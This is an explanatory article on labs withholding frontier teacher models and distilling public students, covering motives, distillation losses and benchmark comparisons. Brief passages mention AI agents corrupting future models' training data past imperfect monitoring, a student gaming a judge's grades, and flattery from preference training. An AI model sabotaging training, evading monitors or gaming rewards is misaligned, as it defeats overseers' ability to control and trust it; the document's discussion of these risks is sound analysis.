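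A lab might withhold the teacher to stop rivals from training directly on its answers. The lab would then be giving up sales of its best model to make rivals learn from a weaker one.

The early versions of the Claude 3.5 Opus story included facts that could support this theory, but they gave other reasons for Anthropic's decision. Patel and colleagues wrote that many open-source and Chinese developers had caught up quickly by training on synthetic data from GPT-4, but cited only cost as Anthropic's reason for withholding Opus. In January 2025, The Algorithmic Bridge extended the story to OpenAI in an essay that its writer labelled "pure speculation". The reasons it offered were running costs, disappointing results and a clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft that would limit Microsoft's rights if OpenAI declared it had built artificial general intelligence.

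The copying theory became prominent in April 2026, when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. AIChief's *Anthropic's Mythos* reports the software engineer David Crawshaw's argument that labs were restricting their top models so that small labs couldn't distill them. A week later, The Economist's *Release tension* (2026) listed three ways in which labs gain by restricting access. The first was protection from copying, and the article called shutting out would-be copiers the surest way to stop them. The others were relief from the chip shortage and more power over companies that build products on AI models.

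Both arguments were about a model with restricted access, which isn't quite the same as a hidden teacher with a public student. A reader who commented on the Dwarkesh Podcast website that month described something closer to the second case, suggesting that companies could stop distillation by keeping their best models private and releasing distilled ones. The distilled models would be useful enough that people wouldn't bother trying to steal the originals. The reader was proposing what companies might do and didn't claim to know what they were already doing.

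Labs say that copying worries them. When Anthropic announced the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it referred to large-scale "attempts to extract ('distill') Claude's capabilities", as quoted in *"Trust Us" Is Not a Control Surface*, an essay attacking the company's restrictions. Willison reproduces a passage from the model's system card, a document about its abilities and risks, in which Anthropic described safeguards that make Claude less effective at helping people build frontier language models, and said that users wouldn't see when these applied.

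These statements are good evidence that Anthropic wants to slow its competitors down, but they concern limits on Fable, a model it chose to sell rather than withhold. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Anthropic rerouted certain requests about distillation to a weaker model.

### Safety and security

Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview because the model was unusually good at finding security flaws. The company wanted organisations to have time to fix their software before attackers could use anything as capable. A week later, OpenAI offered a version of GPT-5.4 with strong hacking skills to vetted users only.

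By November the argument had widened from hacking to whether people could control the models at all. In *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI were struggling to make their strongest models safe enough to release. She spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some people at the companies and in the wider research community were discussing whether to keep new frontier models for internal use instead of releasing them. Others thought the companies should stop training new models entirely.

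An Anthropic spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company's responsibility starts in training and includes its own use of its models. The spokesperson did not rule out withholding a model, saying that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

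Mills' report shows that many insiders take the safety reason seriously, but its sources are anonymous and were describing a debate about future releases. It doesn't show that either company had decided to keep a finished model permanently unreleased. Several employees also told her they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety, which suggests that these companies don't always put safety first.

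Dwarkesh Patel objects that a model too dangerous to release to the public is also too dangerous to use for building its successor. If a company's monitoring can't catch a model helping a customer make a bioweapon, he argues, nobody should trust the same monitoring to catch a group of AI agents corrupting the training data of future models. He proposes that labs not be allowed to use a model to build the next one until that model has been publicly available for at least 90 days.

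His objection is strong if the danger is that the model itself behaves badly. It would also apply to many withheld teachers, because a teacher that writes training examples is helping to build another model. The objection is weaker if the danger is misuse by customers. A model that would help a terrorist is less dangerous when only a few hundred trusted employees can use it, even if the monitoring is imperfect. But the lab would still have to make sure that the student hadn't learned the dangerous skill, or selling the student would defeat the purpose of withholding the teacher.

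### Telling the motives apart

The motives lead to different predictions about which customers a lab would accept and when it would change its mind.

| Main concern | Who could buy access to the teacher? | What would lead to a wider release? |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | anyone who pays enough | more chips, or a cheaper way to run the model |
| Copying | at most, customers the lab trusts not to train rivals | rivals reaching the same level by other means |
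| Safety | at most, customers the lab has vetted | better safeguards, or time to fix vulnerable software |

GPT-4.5 fits the first row. Any developer could query it for four and a half months, and when OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model from the API, it kept it in ChatGPT for paying subscribers. The high price wouldn't have stopped someone determined to copy it either. Ten billion tokens of output would have cost $1.5 million from GPT-4.5, compared with $80,000 from GPT-4.1. The higher price is a lot for a university but not for a company that spends tens of millions of dollars on training.

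Anthropic's reason for holding back Mythos Preview is harder to identify. It turned away customers who were willing to pay, including an Asian bank whose board, according to *Release tension*, demanded to know how it could get access. Cost alone therefore can't explain the decision, unless Anthropic had no chips left to serve them. The refusals don't show whether Anthropic was worried about copying or safety, because an anonymous customer might be a hacker or a rival lab, and restricting access to a short list of known organisations keeps out both.

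Two months later, Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with new safeguards, at about twice the price of its Opus models, whereas Mythos Preview had cost five times as much as Opus 4.6. The better safeguards fit the safety explanation, and the lower price fits the cost explanation. Concern about copying fits less well, because Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* judged Fable 5 to be the smartest model available to the general public. Rivals had therefore not caught up, and a lab that wanted to keep its best answers from them would have had good reason to wait.

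A lab may have more than one motive. When chips are scarce, it loses little by turning away customers who want the teacher, because it can use the same chips to serve the student. Even a mild worry about copying or safety could be enough to keep the teacher private. The motives would be easier to tell apart if the shortage ended. If a lab had spare chips and safeguards it trusted but still refused to sell its best model at any price, the refusal would be hard to explain without a worry about copying or some other commercial advantage.

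## How does the teacher's ability get into the student?

A lab can pass a teacher's ability to a student in four main ways. It can train the student to match the teacher's output probabilities or to reproduce text the teacher wrote. It can also have the teacher score each token the student writes, or use the teacher as a judge in reinforcement learning. A rival that gets only text from the released student can train its own model on that text and use the student as a judge, but it can't use probability matching or token scoring, because both require output probabilities.

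### Matching the teacher's probabilities

To choose the next token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a *logit*, and converts the scores into probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used a conversion with an adjustable temperature, T:

probability of token i = exp(scoreᵢ ÷ T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(scoreⱼ ÷ T)

A temperature of 1 gives the ordinary probabilities. A higher temperature flattens them, so very small probabilities become large enough to affect the student's training.

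Suppose the text so far is "She poured the tea into her" and the teacher has three options for the next token, with invented scores of 6 for "cup", 4 for "mug" and 0 for "shoe".

| Next token | Correct answer only | Teacher, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 100% | 87.9% | 70.5% |
| mug | 0% | 11.9% | 25.9% |
| shoe | 0% | 0.2% | 3.5% |

Ordinary training gives the student only the word that actually came next, "cup". With this *hard target*, "mug" is as wrong as "shoe". The teacher's probabilities are *soft targets*, and at T = 1 they make "mug" about 55 times as likely as "shoe".

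Suppose the student currently gives "cup" 60%, "mug" 10% and "shoe" 30%. Training pushes each word's score up or down in proportion to the gap between the target and the student's probability. The hard target pushes "cup" up and both other words down, although "mug" is a good continuation. The soft targets push "cup" up, "mug" up very slightly and "shoe" firmly down. Ordinary training would teach the student the same thing, but only after it had seen many similar sentences, some of which ended in "mug".

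Hinton and colleagues combined both kinds of target in one *loss*, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

loss = a × T² × (−Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ) + (1 − a) × (−log q(correct token))

Here p stands for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's. The first part uses temperature T for both models, and the second uses a temperature of 1. The factor T² compensates for the soft targets' gradients, which shrink roughly with the square of the temperature. The number a sets the balance between the two parts, and the best results generally came from giving the hard targets much less weight. The hard targets still helped, because a small student can't match its teacher exactly and does better if its errors lean towards the correct answer.

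One of the paper's experiments, on handwritten digits, shows how much information soft targets can hold. The researchers removed every picture of a 3 from the student's training material. The student still recognised 87% of the 3s in the test, and 98.6% after they adjusted a single parameter, using the test itself to choose the adjustment. It had learned to recognise 3s from the small probabilities of being a 3 that the teacher gave to pictures of other digits. A teacher's probabilities can therefore give a student an ability that the examples themselves hardly show.

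In language models, the same idea applies at every token. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's report on an earlier family of its downloadable models, gives the formula as −Σ p log q, with no temperature and no separate term for the correct token.

Soft targets can help even when the teacher has trained on the same text as the student. This was the case in an experiment in *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026), where the teacher was GPT-2 medium, a small and old language model. The student that matched the teacher's probabilities needed fewer training steps than one that learned from the text alone. The reduction was largest where the next token was hard to predict, as the tea example would suggest, since a hard target is most misleading where several words would fit.

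A lab can go further and train the student to match the teacher's internal calculations. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a loss that adds up the distances between the hidden states of selected layers in the two models, after converting the student's to the same dimensions as the teacher's. This requires the teacher's hidden states as well as its probabilities, so only someone who holds the weights can do it.

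### Handling a hundred thousand probabilities per token

The full list of probabilities is hard to store because it is so large. Hugging Face's *Distilling 100B+ Models 40x Faster with TRL* (2026) puts its size at about 150 million numbers for a 1,000-token text, because the vocabulary of Alibaba's Qwen models has about 150,000 entries. With a vocabulary of that size, the 22 trillion tokens of Llama 4 Maverick's training text would require 3.3 × 10^18 numbers, or 6.6 million terabytes at two bytes each.

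Google keeps only a small part of the list. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on that family, describes a "k-sparse" approximation, in which only k tokens have a probability above zero. This still multiplies storage and data traffic by k compared with plain text, but Google judged the improvement in its smaller models worth it. The report doesn't specify k or how Google picks the tokens. For Gemma 3, Google used a sample of 256 tokens rather than the more obvious choice of the k most likely. That sample would be nearly 600 times smaller than a list of 150,000.

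How the lab shortens the list matters. A few tokens usually hold most of the probability, but *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which keeping too few tokens made the student perform worse than training on the full list did. In the tea example, keeping only "cup" and "mug" would teach the student that "shoe" is impossible rather than unlikely. The error is small for one word, but it affects every rare token in the vocabulary. Random sampling avoids this bias because it sometimes picks rare tokens.

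When Meta codistilled Maverick from Behemoth, it used a new loss that "dynamically weights the soft and hard targets through training". In the formula above, this means the weight a changes during training.

Meta hasn't published the formula or said whether the weight shifts toward soft or hard targets during training. Shifting toward soft targets would make sense because Behemoth was still learning when it produced the early ones, which were presumably worse. But it could also make sense to start with soft targets, because the student learns quickly from them, and move to hard ones later so that the student doesn't copy the teacher's mistakes.

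### Training on the teacher's text

The teacher can also write answers for the student to reproduce. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, developed this method for machine translation. Ideally, the student would match the probability that the teacher gives to every possible complete translation y of a sentence x:

loss = −Σ_y p(y | x) log q(y | x)

Nobody can compute this sum, because the number of possible translations grows exponentially with their length. Kim and Rush replaced it with a single translation, ŷ, the best one that the teacher could find:

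loss = −log q(ŷ | x)

In machine translation, developers can train a teacher, have it translate every sentence in the training set, and train the student on those translations. The last step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so a rival can do it too.

Replacing the whole sum with a single translation worked better than matching probabilities word by word, even though that translation accounted on average for only about 1.3% of the teacher's total probability in the English–German experiment. The scores below are BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, and higher is better. In the first column the model commits to one word at a time, and in the second it uses *beam search*, which tracks several partial translations at once.

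| English–German model | One word at a time | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 221 million parameters | 17.7 | 19.5 |
| Student, 84 million, no distillation | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Student, matching word probabilities | 15.4 | 17.7 |
| Student, trained on the teacher's text | 18.9 | 19.0 |

Kim and Rush think training on the teacher's text worked well because a small student doesn't waste capacity on imitating every translation the teacher might have given. The comparison somewhat disadvantages word probabilities, though, because the student that matched the probabilities learned from human translations, while the other learned from the teacher's, which may have been easier to imitate. Both models are also tiny by current standards. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a rival with only the teacher's text must learn much less than a lab with the full probabilities.

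There is also a theoretical reason for caution. Kim and Rush note that the ideal loss equals the average of −log q(y | x) over translations drawn at random from the teacher. Somebody who trains on enough of a model's text is therefore matching its probabilities, one noisy sample at a time. This can take a lot of text. In the tea example, a rival would need about 460 samples of the next word, on average, to see "shoe" once, whereas the lab can read its probability directly.

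### Keeping only the answers that pass

A teacher makes mistakes, and a student trained on its text will copy them. In *rejection sampling*, the developer has the teacher write many answers to each problem and keeps only those that pass a check, such as comparison with a known solution for a maths problem or a set of tests for a program.

Alibaba used this method at the start of the reasoning training for its largest Qwen3 models. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), an earlier reasoning model, QwQ-32B, wrote several responses to each problem. The developers removed responses that had a wrong final answer, repeated themselves, switched languages, showed signs of guessing or included a summary that contradicted the reasoning. When QwQ-32B kept failing on a problem, human annotators assessed its responses. QwQ-32B was much smaller than the largest model it helped train, which has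 235 billion parameters in total.

Rejection sampling can produce training material that is better than the teacher's typical output. If a teacher solves a problem on 20% of its attempts and writes 16 answers, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.8^16, or about 97%. The student then trains on a correct solution to a problem that the teacher usually gets wrong, so it could in principle become more accurate than the teacher on single attempts.

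Rejection sampling depends on how well the check identifies good answers. Checking only the final number can let through a solution with faulty reasoning, and an essay has no answer key to check against. A rival can use rejection sampling on the released student's answers and run the check on its own computers, but it has to pay for the rejected answers as well as the ones it keeps.

### Letting the student write and the teacher score

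When a student trains only on its teacher's text, its training doesn't include its own mistakes. If it later writes something its teacher wouldn't have written, it has to continue from text that its training didn't cover, and one error can lead to another. Researchers call this problem *exposure bias*.

On-policy distillation avoids it by having the student write the training text:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
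2. The teacher reads the answer and computes the probability it would have given to each token.
3. Training makes the student less likely to write tokens that the teacher found less probable than the student did, and more likely to write those it found more probable.

Here the teacher only processes finished answers, and it can process all the tokens in an answer at once, which is much faster than generating them one by one.

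The usual loss is the *reverse KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler, which measures how far the student's probabilities q are from the teacher's p:

reverse KL = Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ ÷ pᵢ)

Forward KL, Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ ÷ qᵢ), swaps the roles of the two models. Apart from a constant, it equals the soft-target loss in the Gemma 2 formula. It mostly penalises the student for giving too little probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher, while reverse KL mostly penalises it for generating tokens that are unlikely under the teacher.

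The student in the tea example gave "shoe" a 30% chance, against the teacher's 0.2%. The forward divergence is only 0.35, and "shoe" contributes almost nothing to it because the teacher hardly ever uses the word. The reverse divergence is 1.23, and "shoe" accounts for all of it. A small student can't cover everything its teacher might write, so it makes sense to focus on removing the outright mistakes.

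A lab doesn't even need the whole list of probabilities for this. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, use a version that needs one number from the teacher for each token the student wrote:

token's score = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student writes "shoe", the score is −4.9 and training makes the word much less likely. If it writes "cup", the score is +0.4 and training makes it slightly more likely. In effect, this is reinforcement learning with a separate reward for every token.

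Ordinary reinforcement learning usually gives one reward for a whole answer, which may be thousands of tokens long. If the student gets a maths problem wrong, that reward doesn't show where the mistake is. A teacher's scores for each token can mark the line where the mistake happened.

Alibaba first trained the student, an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, on text from larger models. From that starting point, it compared reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation, using only maths and programming problems for both. The table gives the results on two years of the AIME, an American maths competition; LiveCodeBench, a programming test; and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

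| Qwen3 8B student | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | 55.6 | not given |
| After reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| After on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results on all four tests with a tenth of the computing time. However, that figure excludes the time spent training the teacher, which itself went through reinforcement learning. Distillation therefore saves computing time for a lab that already has a strong teacher, but might not for one that would have to build the teacher first.

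The developers also argue that distillation teaches the student to solve new problems, while reinforcement learning only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. Their evidence is the share of AIME problems the student solved at least once in 64 attempts. Distillation raised this share from 90.0% to 93.3% on one year's exam and from 83.3% to 86.7% on another's, while reinforcement learning left both unchanged. Each exam has only 30 problems, so each gain is a single problem. The argument is plausible, but this is weak evidence for it.

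### Several teachers for one student

Many labs now use on-policy distillation to merge specialist copies of one model into a single student. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, calls this multi-teacher on-policy distillation, and Hugging Face lists DeepSeek-V4 among the other models that use it. The student starts as another copy of the original model. It writes answers to problems from all the specialists' fields, and the specialist in the relevant field scores each answer.

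Ma and colleagues, several of whom work at Xiaomi, compared on-policy distillation with other ways of combining abilities in maths, following instructions and software engineering. Their student was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. On-policy distillation recovered 94% of the gap, averaged over the three fields, and reinforcement learning on all three at once recovered 88%.

Fine-tuning the student on the specialists' text recovered 82% of the gap on average, but results varied widely between fields. The student slightly outscored its teacher on following instructions, but recovered only 65% of the gap on software engineering, compared with 95% for on-policy distillation. Exposure bias may explain this, since fixing a bug in a large program can take dozens of steps and an early mistake can affect many later ones, though the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. If exposure bias is the cause,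 a rival that has only text is at the greatest disadvantage on long tasks.

In a further test, Ma and colleagues replaced the maths specialist with a much larger and stronger model, Qwen3-235B. The student's score on the 2026 AIME fell from its starting score of 54.5% to 51.6%. With another version of the loss, which used the teacher's 64 most likely tokens at each position, training broke down after about 18 steps and the score dropped to 0.4%. The student and the large teacher wrote so differently that the initial divergence between them was about five times as large as with the specialist, and most of the teacher's scores only marked the student's text as improbable.

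This seems to contradict Alibaba's success with the same large model as a teacher. The results probably differ because Alibaba first trained its students on text from the larger Qwen3 models, which made the students' writing more like that of those models, whereas Ma and colleagues' student had learned maths mainly from a public collection of reasoning traces. A lab with a very large withheld teacher would probably also have to train its student on the teacher's text before using token scores.

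### The teacher as judge

A teacher can also grade the student's own answers instead of supplying text or probabilities for it to match. The student writes several answers to a question, the teacher scores each one, and reinforcement learning makes the better ones more likely. If four answers receive 2, 5, 5 and 8 points, the average is 5, so training makes the 8-point answer more likely and the 2-point answer less likely, and leaves the other two alone.

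Using a model as a judge is most useful where answers can't be checked automatically. Patel and AJ (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, explain that labs have a model grade such answers against a *rubric*, a written list of what a good answer should contain. They expect better models to make better judges, because a model that can reason can interpret the rubric and detect finer differences between answers. This gives a lab a reason to use its strongest model as the judge, even if that model is too expensive to sell.

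Qwen3's developers used an older model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to grade answers by comparing them with a reference solution. For questions without a reference, they trained a separate *reward model*, which reads an answer and returns a score. The standard way to train one is to show it pairs of answers and use this loss:

loss = −log σ(score of better answer − score of worse answer)

The function σ turns any number into a probability, so the loss is small when the reward model ranks the pair correctly. Qwen's developers used human preferences to decide which answer was better, but a teacher model can judge the answers far more cheaply. The reward model then scores millions of new answers according to the teacher's preferences, so the teacher doesn't have to be run again.

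Developers can also use a judge model to select the student's training data. Meta used Llama models to label fine-tuning examples by difficulty, and dropped more than half of Maverick's as too easy.

Judging passes on less information than the other methods. A grade from 1 to 10 holds at most 3.3 bits, however long the answer is, and it can't show the student how to do something the student never manages by itself. The student may also learn to get higher grades without getting any better. Patel and AJ attribute GPT-4o's tendency to flatter its users partly to reinforcement learning on user preferences. But recognising a good proof is often easier than writing one, so a student could learn to write answers that its teacher can grade but couldn't have produced.

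### What the lab can do and the rival cannot

The table compares what a lab can do with its withheld teacher and what a rival can do with only text from the released student.

| Method | What the learner needs | Lab, using its withheld teacher | Rival, using the released student's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching output probabilities | the probabilities at each token, in full or in part | yes | no |
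| Matching internal calculations | hidden states | yes | no |
| Training on written answers | text | yes, including full reasoning traces | yes, but usually without the full reasoning |
| Rejection sampling | many answers and a way to check them | yes | yes, if it pays for every attempt |
| On-policy distillation | a probability for each token the learner wrote | yes | no, though it can ask for grades instead |
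| Teacher as judge | grades or preferences | yes | yes, with the released student as judge |

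## How much of the teacher's ability does the student keep?

A student can keep most of its teacher's skill at maths and programming, but it usually keeps less of the teacher's knowledge. In the best-documented case, DeepSeek compared a student with 32 billion parameters to its teacher and to a similar model trained without a teacher. The student closed about 78% of the gap between the other two on competition maths, but only 43% on difficult science questions. These losses limit what a rival can learn from a released student.

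### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, along with six smaller student models of various sizes. R1's scores are public, so outsiders can calculate the gap recovered. All of these models are weak by the standards of late 2026, but they still provide a useful controlled comparison because DeepSeek fine-tuned all six students on the same data and gave them the same tests.

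The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives these scores for R1 and the four students built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. MATH-500 is a set of 500 maths problems, mostly easier than the AIME's.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 671 billion (37 billion active) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
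| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

Scores fall as the student gets smaller, but how much they fall depends on the test. The smallest student scores 86% as high as R1 on MATH-500 but only 36% as high on the AIME. An easy test makes distillation look nearly lossless because even a weak student can solve most of the problems.

The student scores lower on the AIME partly because it is less reliable. On single attempts, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 24 points below R1. DeepSeek also had each model attempt every problem 64 times and graded its most common answer. The student then scored 83.3% and R1 scored 86.7%, a difference of one problem out of 30. The student could find the right answer to nearly all the problems R1 could, but it needed many more tries to settle on it.

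The training set had 804,745 examples averaging about 5,400 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in total. That is 0.03% of what DeepSeek's own base model was pretrained on. About 600,000 of the examples were reasoning problems, with answers that DeepSeek selected by rejection sampling. Most of the other 200,000, on subjects such as writing and translation, came from the training data of an earlier DeepSeek model, V3. DeepSeek trained the students to reproduce this text in two or three passes, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. A footnote in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that the students also had access to the teacher's output probabilities, but DeepSeek's paper describes only supervised fine-tuning on text.

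The students were trained on the output of an unfinished version of R1. DeepSeek generated the reasoning examples after the first of two rounds of reinforcement learning, when the model scored 74.0 on the AIME, a maths exam, and 70.7 on GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark. The 32-billion-parameter student scored only 1.4 points lower than that version in maths, but 8.6 points lower in science.

DeepSeek also fine-tuned its own full-sized base model on the same 800,000 examples, as a step towards the finished R1. The result scored 78.1 on the AIME and 71.2 on GPQA-Diamond, slightly better than the version that had written the examples. So training on the examples could bring a large model up to the teacher's level, and the smaller students probably fell short because of their size or what they had learned before. The comparison is a little unfair to the students, because the large model started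 from the same base model as the teacher and so already had the same knowledge.

### How much of the gap the students recovered

Calculating the gap recovered also requires the base models' scores, which the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) provides for GPQA.

| Student | Base model's score | Student's score | Share of R1's score | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion | 48.0 | 62.1 | 87% | 60% |
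| 14 billion | 32.8 | 59.1 | 83% | 68% |
| 7 billion | 36.4 | 49.1 | 69% | 36% |
| 1.5 billion | 24.2 | 33.8 | 47% | 20% |

The smallest student's result looks much worse by this measure. GPQA questions have four answer choices, so random guessing scores about 25%, and the smallest base model did no better than that. Guessing could account for nearly three-quarters of the student's 33.8 points.

The base scores are approximate. DeepSeek built its two smallest students on Qwen2.5-Math, a specialist version, but the *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) lists no GPQA score for its base models, so the table uses the ordinary versions. Alibaba also tested its models with five worked examples in the prompt and calls the test simply GPQA, whereas DeepSeek used the Diamond subset. The difference in method can matter a lot. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) measured the ordinary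 7-billion base model at 26.9 on GPQA-Diamond, which would raise the gap recovered from 36% to 50%. Alibaba's 14-billion model also scored lower than its 7-billion one, which is odd, so the 14-billion student's lead over the 32-billion student may not mean much. The difference between the largest and smallest students is more convincing.

A raw base model is also too weak a comparison, since a developer with no teacher would still train it further. DeepSeek provided a better one by giving the 32-billion-parameter base model more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on maths, programming and science problems. The following results use that model as the starting point.

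| Test | Reinforcement learning, no teacher | Distilled student | R1 | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 | 78% |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 | 66% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 | 47% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 | 43% |

The MATH-500 figure is unstable because the gap is only 5.7 points. On the other three tests, the student recovered the most in competition maths and the least in science, where a correct answer often depends on knowing an obscure fact.

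The training data could explain much of this pattern. Maths made up 56% of the tokens and programming 36%, while science and engineering made up about 1%. The student might have been better at science if DeepSeek had trained it on more science problems. To show that some abilities are inherently harder to pass on, researchers would need to compare students that learn from the same text with and without a teacher.

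### Why reasoning passes on more easily than facts

*Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2026) tests distillation during *mid-training*. In this stage, between pretraining and fine-tuning, the model still learns to predict the next token, but on a smaller collection of carefully chosen text. The student was OLMo-2 1B, an open model with a billion parameters that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. The researchers trained it on 60 billion more, either in the ordinary way or with help from the output probabilities of a larger OLMo-2 model.

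The table shows average scores with a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The factual tests consist of open-ended trivia questions, so the student has to produce the answer itself. The last two columns give the scores after every version of the student had gone through the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with no further distillation.

| Mid-training method | Reasoning | Factual recall | Reasoning, after further training | Factual recall, after further training |
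|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 26.1 | 30.3 | 38.5 | 27.5 |
| Standard distillation | 36.1 | 29.0 | 45.7 | 27.4 |
| Switch distillation | 44.7 | 29.3 | 50.6 | 28.2 |

Standard distillation improved reasoning by 10 points but left factual recall 1.3 points behind ordinary training. After further training, the recall deficit disappeared and most of the reasoning advantage remained. Distillation therefore sped up the learning of reasoning and slightly slowed the learning of facts, which is not enough to conclude that it destroys knowledge. When He and colleagues distilled into a new student from the start of pretraining, moderate amounts of distillation improved both reasoning and factual recall.

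They attribute the difference to how certain the teacher is. A good teacher is often sure of the next token in a maths solution, less sure in ordinary prose, and least sure when predicting rare facts. By the start of mid-training, the student already knew 67% of the facts in the fifth the teacher was most certain about, but only 5% in the fifth it was least certain about. Most of the facts the student still had to learn were ones the teacher was also unsure of.

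To see why this slows learning, suppose the training text reads "the composer was born in Graz", and the teacher gives "Graz" a probability of only 10%. Standard distillation in this experiment gave equal weight to the text and the teacher, so the target for "Graz" is halfway between 100% and 10%, or 55%. If the student currently gives it 1%, the push towards "Graz" is proportional to a 99-point gap in ordinary training and a 54-point gap in distillation. The other 45% of the target pulls the student towards other towns. For the facts with the least certain teacher predictions, He and colleagues found that distillation pushed towards the right answer about half as hard as ordinary training.

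Their remedy, *switch distillation*, uses the teacher's probabilities only for the 20% of tokens where the teacher is most certain, and the actual text for the rest. This produced the best reasoning scores and ended with slightly better recall than ordinary training. A lab that can read its teacher's probabilities therefore has some control over what the student keeps. But the models in this experiment were tiny compared with a commercial teacher, and the balance between reasoning and recall may be different at larger sizes.

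A student trained on a teacher's text can miss knowledge simply because the text doesn't contain it. A useful habit, such as checking a calculation before moving on, can appear in hundreds of thousands of worked solutions, while an obscure fact may not appear in any. In an extreme example, DeepSeek's smallest student learned to work through competition problems without becoming a more capable model overall. It scored 28.9 on the AIME, about three times GPT-4o's 9.3, but only 33.8 on GPQA-Diamond, where GPT-4o scored 49.9.

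### GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini

Commercial models show a similar unevenness, although the evidence that they are teacher and student is weaker. Epoch AI reports that people who compared answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini preferred the larger model's about 56% of the time. It assumes that OpenAI distilled the mini model from the full one, but OpenAI's system card, *GPT-5*, describes the smaller model only as the "mini version" of the larger one. OpenAI also sold both, so GPT-5 wasn't withheld even if it was the teacher.

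A 56% preference for GPT-5 is close to an even split, but the difference on hard questions could still be large. People would vote this way if they couldn't tell the models apart on 88% of questions and always preferred GPT-5 on the other 12%. Most people probably don't ask a chatbot many questions that only the larger model can answer.

Harder tests show wider gaps. *Model Comparison*, on the site LLM Stats, lists GPT-5 at 85.7% on GPQA and GPT-5 mini at 82.3%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of specialist questions from many academic fields, they score 24.8% and 16.7%. So the mini gets 96% of the larger model's score on the first test and 67% on the second. Epoch AI also observes that OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tasks that require recalling a lot of knowledge.

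The pattern is even clearer for a later pair of models. The scores below come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4 mini and nano*.

| Test | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | Mini's share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified (using a computer) | 75.0 | 72.1 | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 93.0 | 88.0 | 95% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 39.8 | 28.2 | 71% |
| Finding details in very long texts | 86.0 | 47.7 | 55% |

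In the last test, a model must tell apart eight similar items scattered through a text of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens. A customer who looked only at the first two rows might think the mini was almost as good as the full model and be surprised by its performance on a long legal file.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of distillation, because a small model trained without a teacher might have the same weaknesses, or worse ones. But for anyone querying the released model, it makes little difference whether an ability is missing because distillation failed to pass it on or because the model is small.

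### When a stronger teacher makes a worse student

A lab might expect to get a better student by building a better teacher. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, found that this works only up to a point. They trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens, and looked for a formula that would predict the student's loss on ordinary web text. Their formula has this general form:

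student's loss = teacher's loss + G × (A ÷ Nᵅ + B ÷ Dᵝ)ᵞ

N is the number of parameters in the student, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and A, B and the exponents are constants the researchers estimated from their experiments. The part in brackets gets smaller as the student gets larger or trains on more tokens, so a student with unlimited size and data would match its teacher. The teacher's size and training matter only through the teacher's loss, so a small teacher with long training is as good as a large one with the same loss.

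The difficulty comes from the factor G, which grows as the teacher improves relative to what the student can learn, because a better teacher is harder to imitate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three teachers have losses of 2.6, 2.4 and 2.2, and that the second part of the formula comes to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. The students' losses are then 2.8, 2.7 and 2.8. The middle teacher produces the best student, and the strongest teacher's student is no better than the weakest teacher's.

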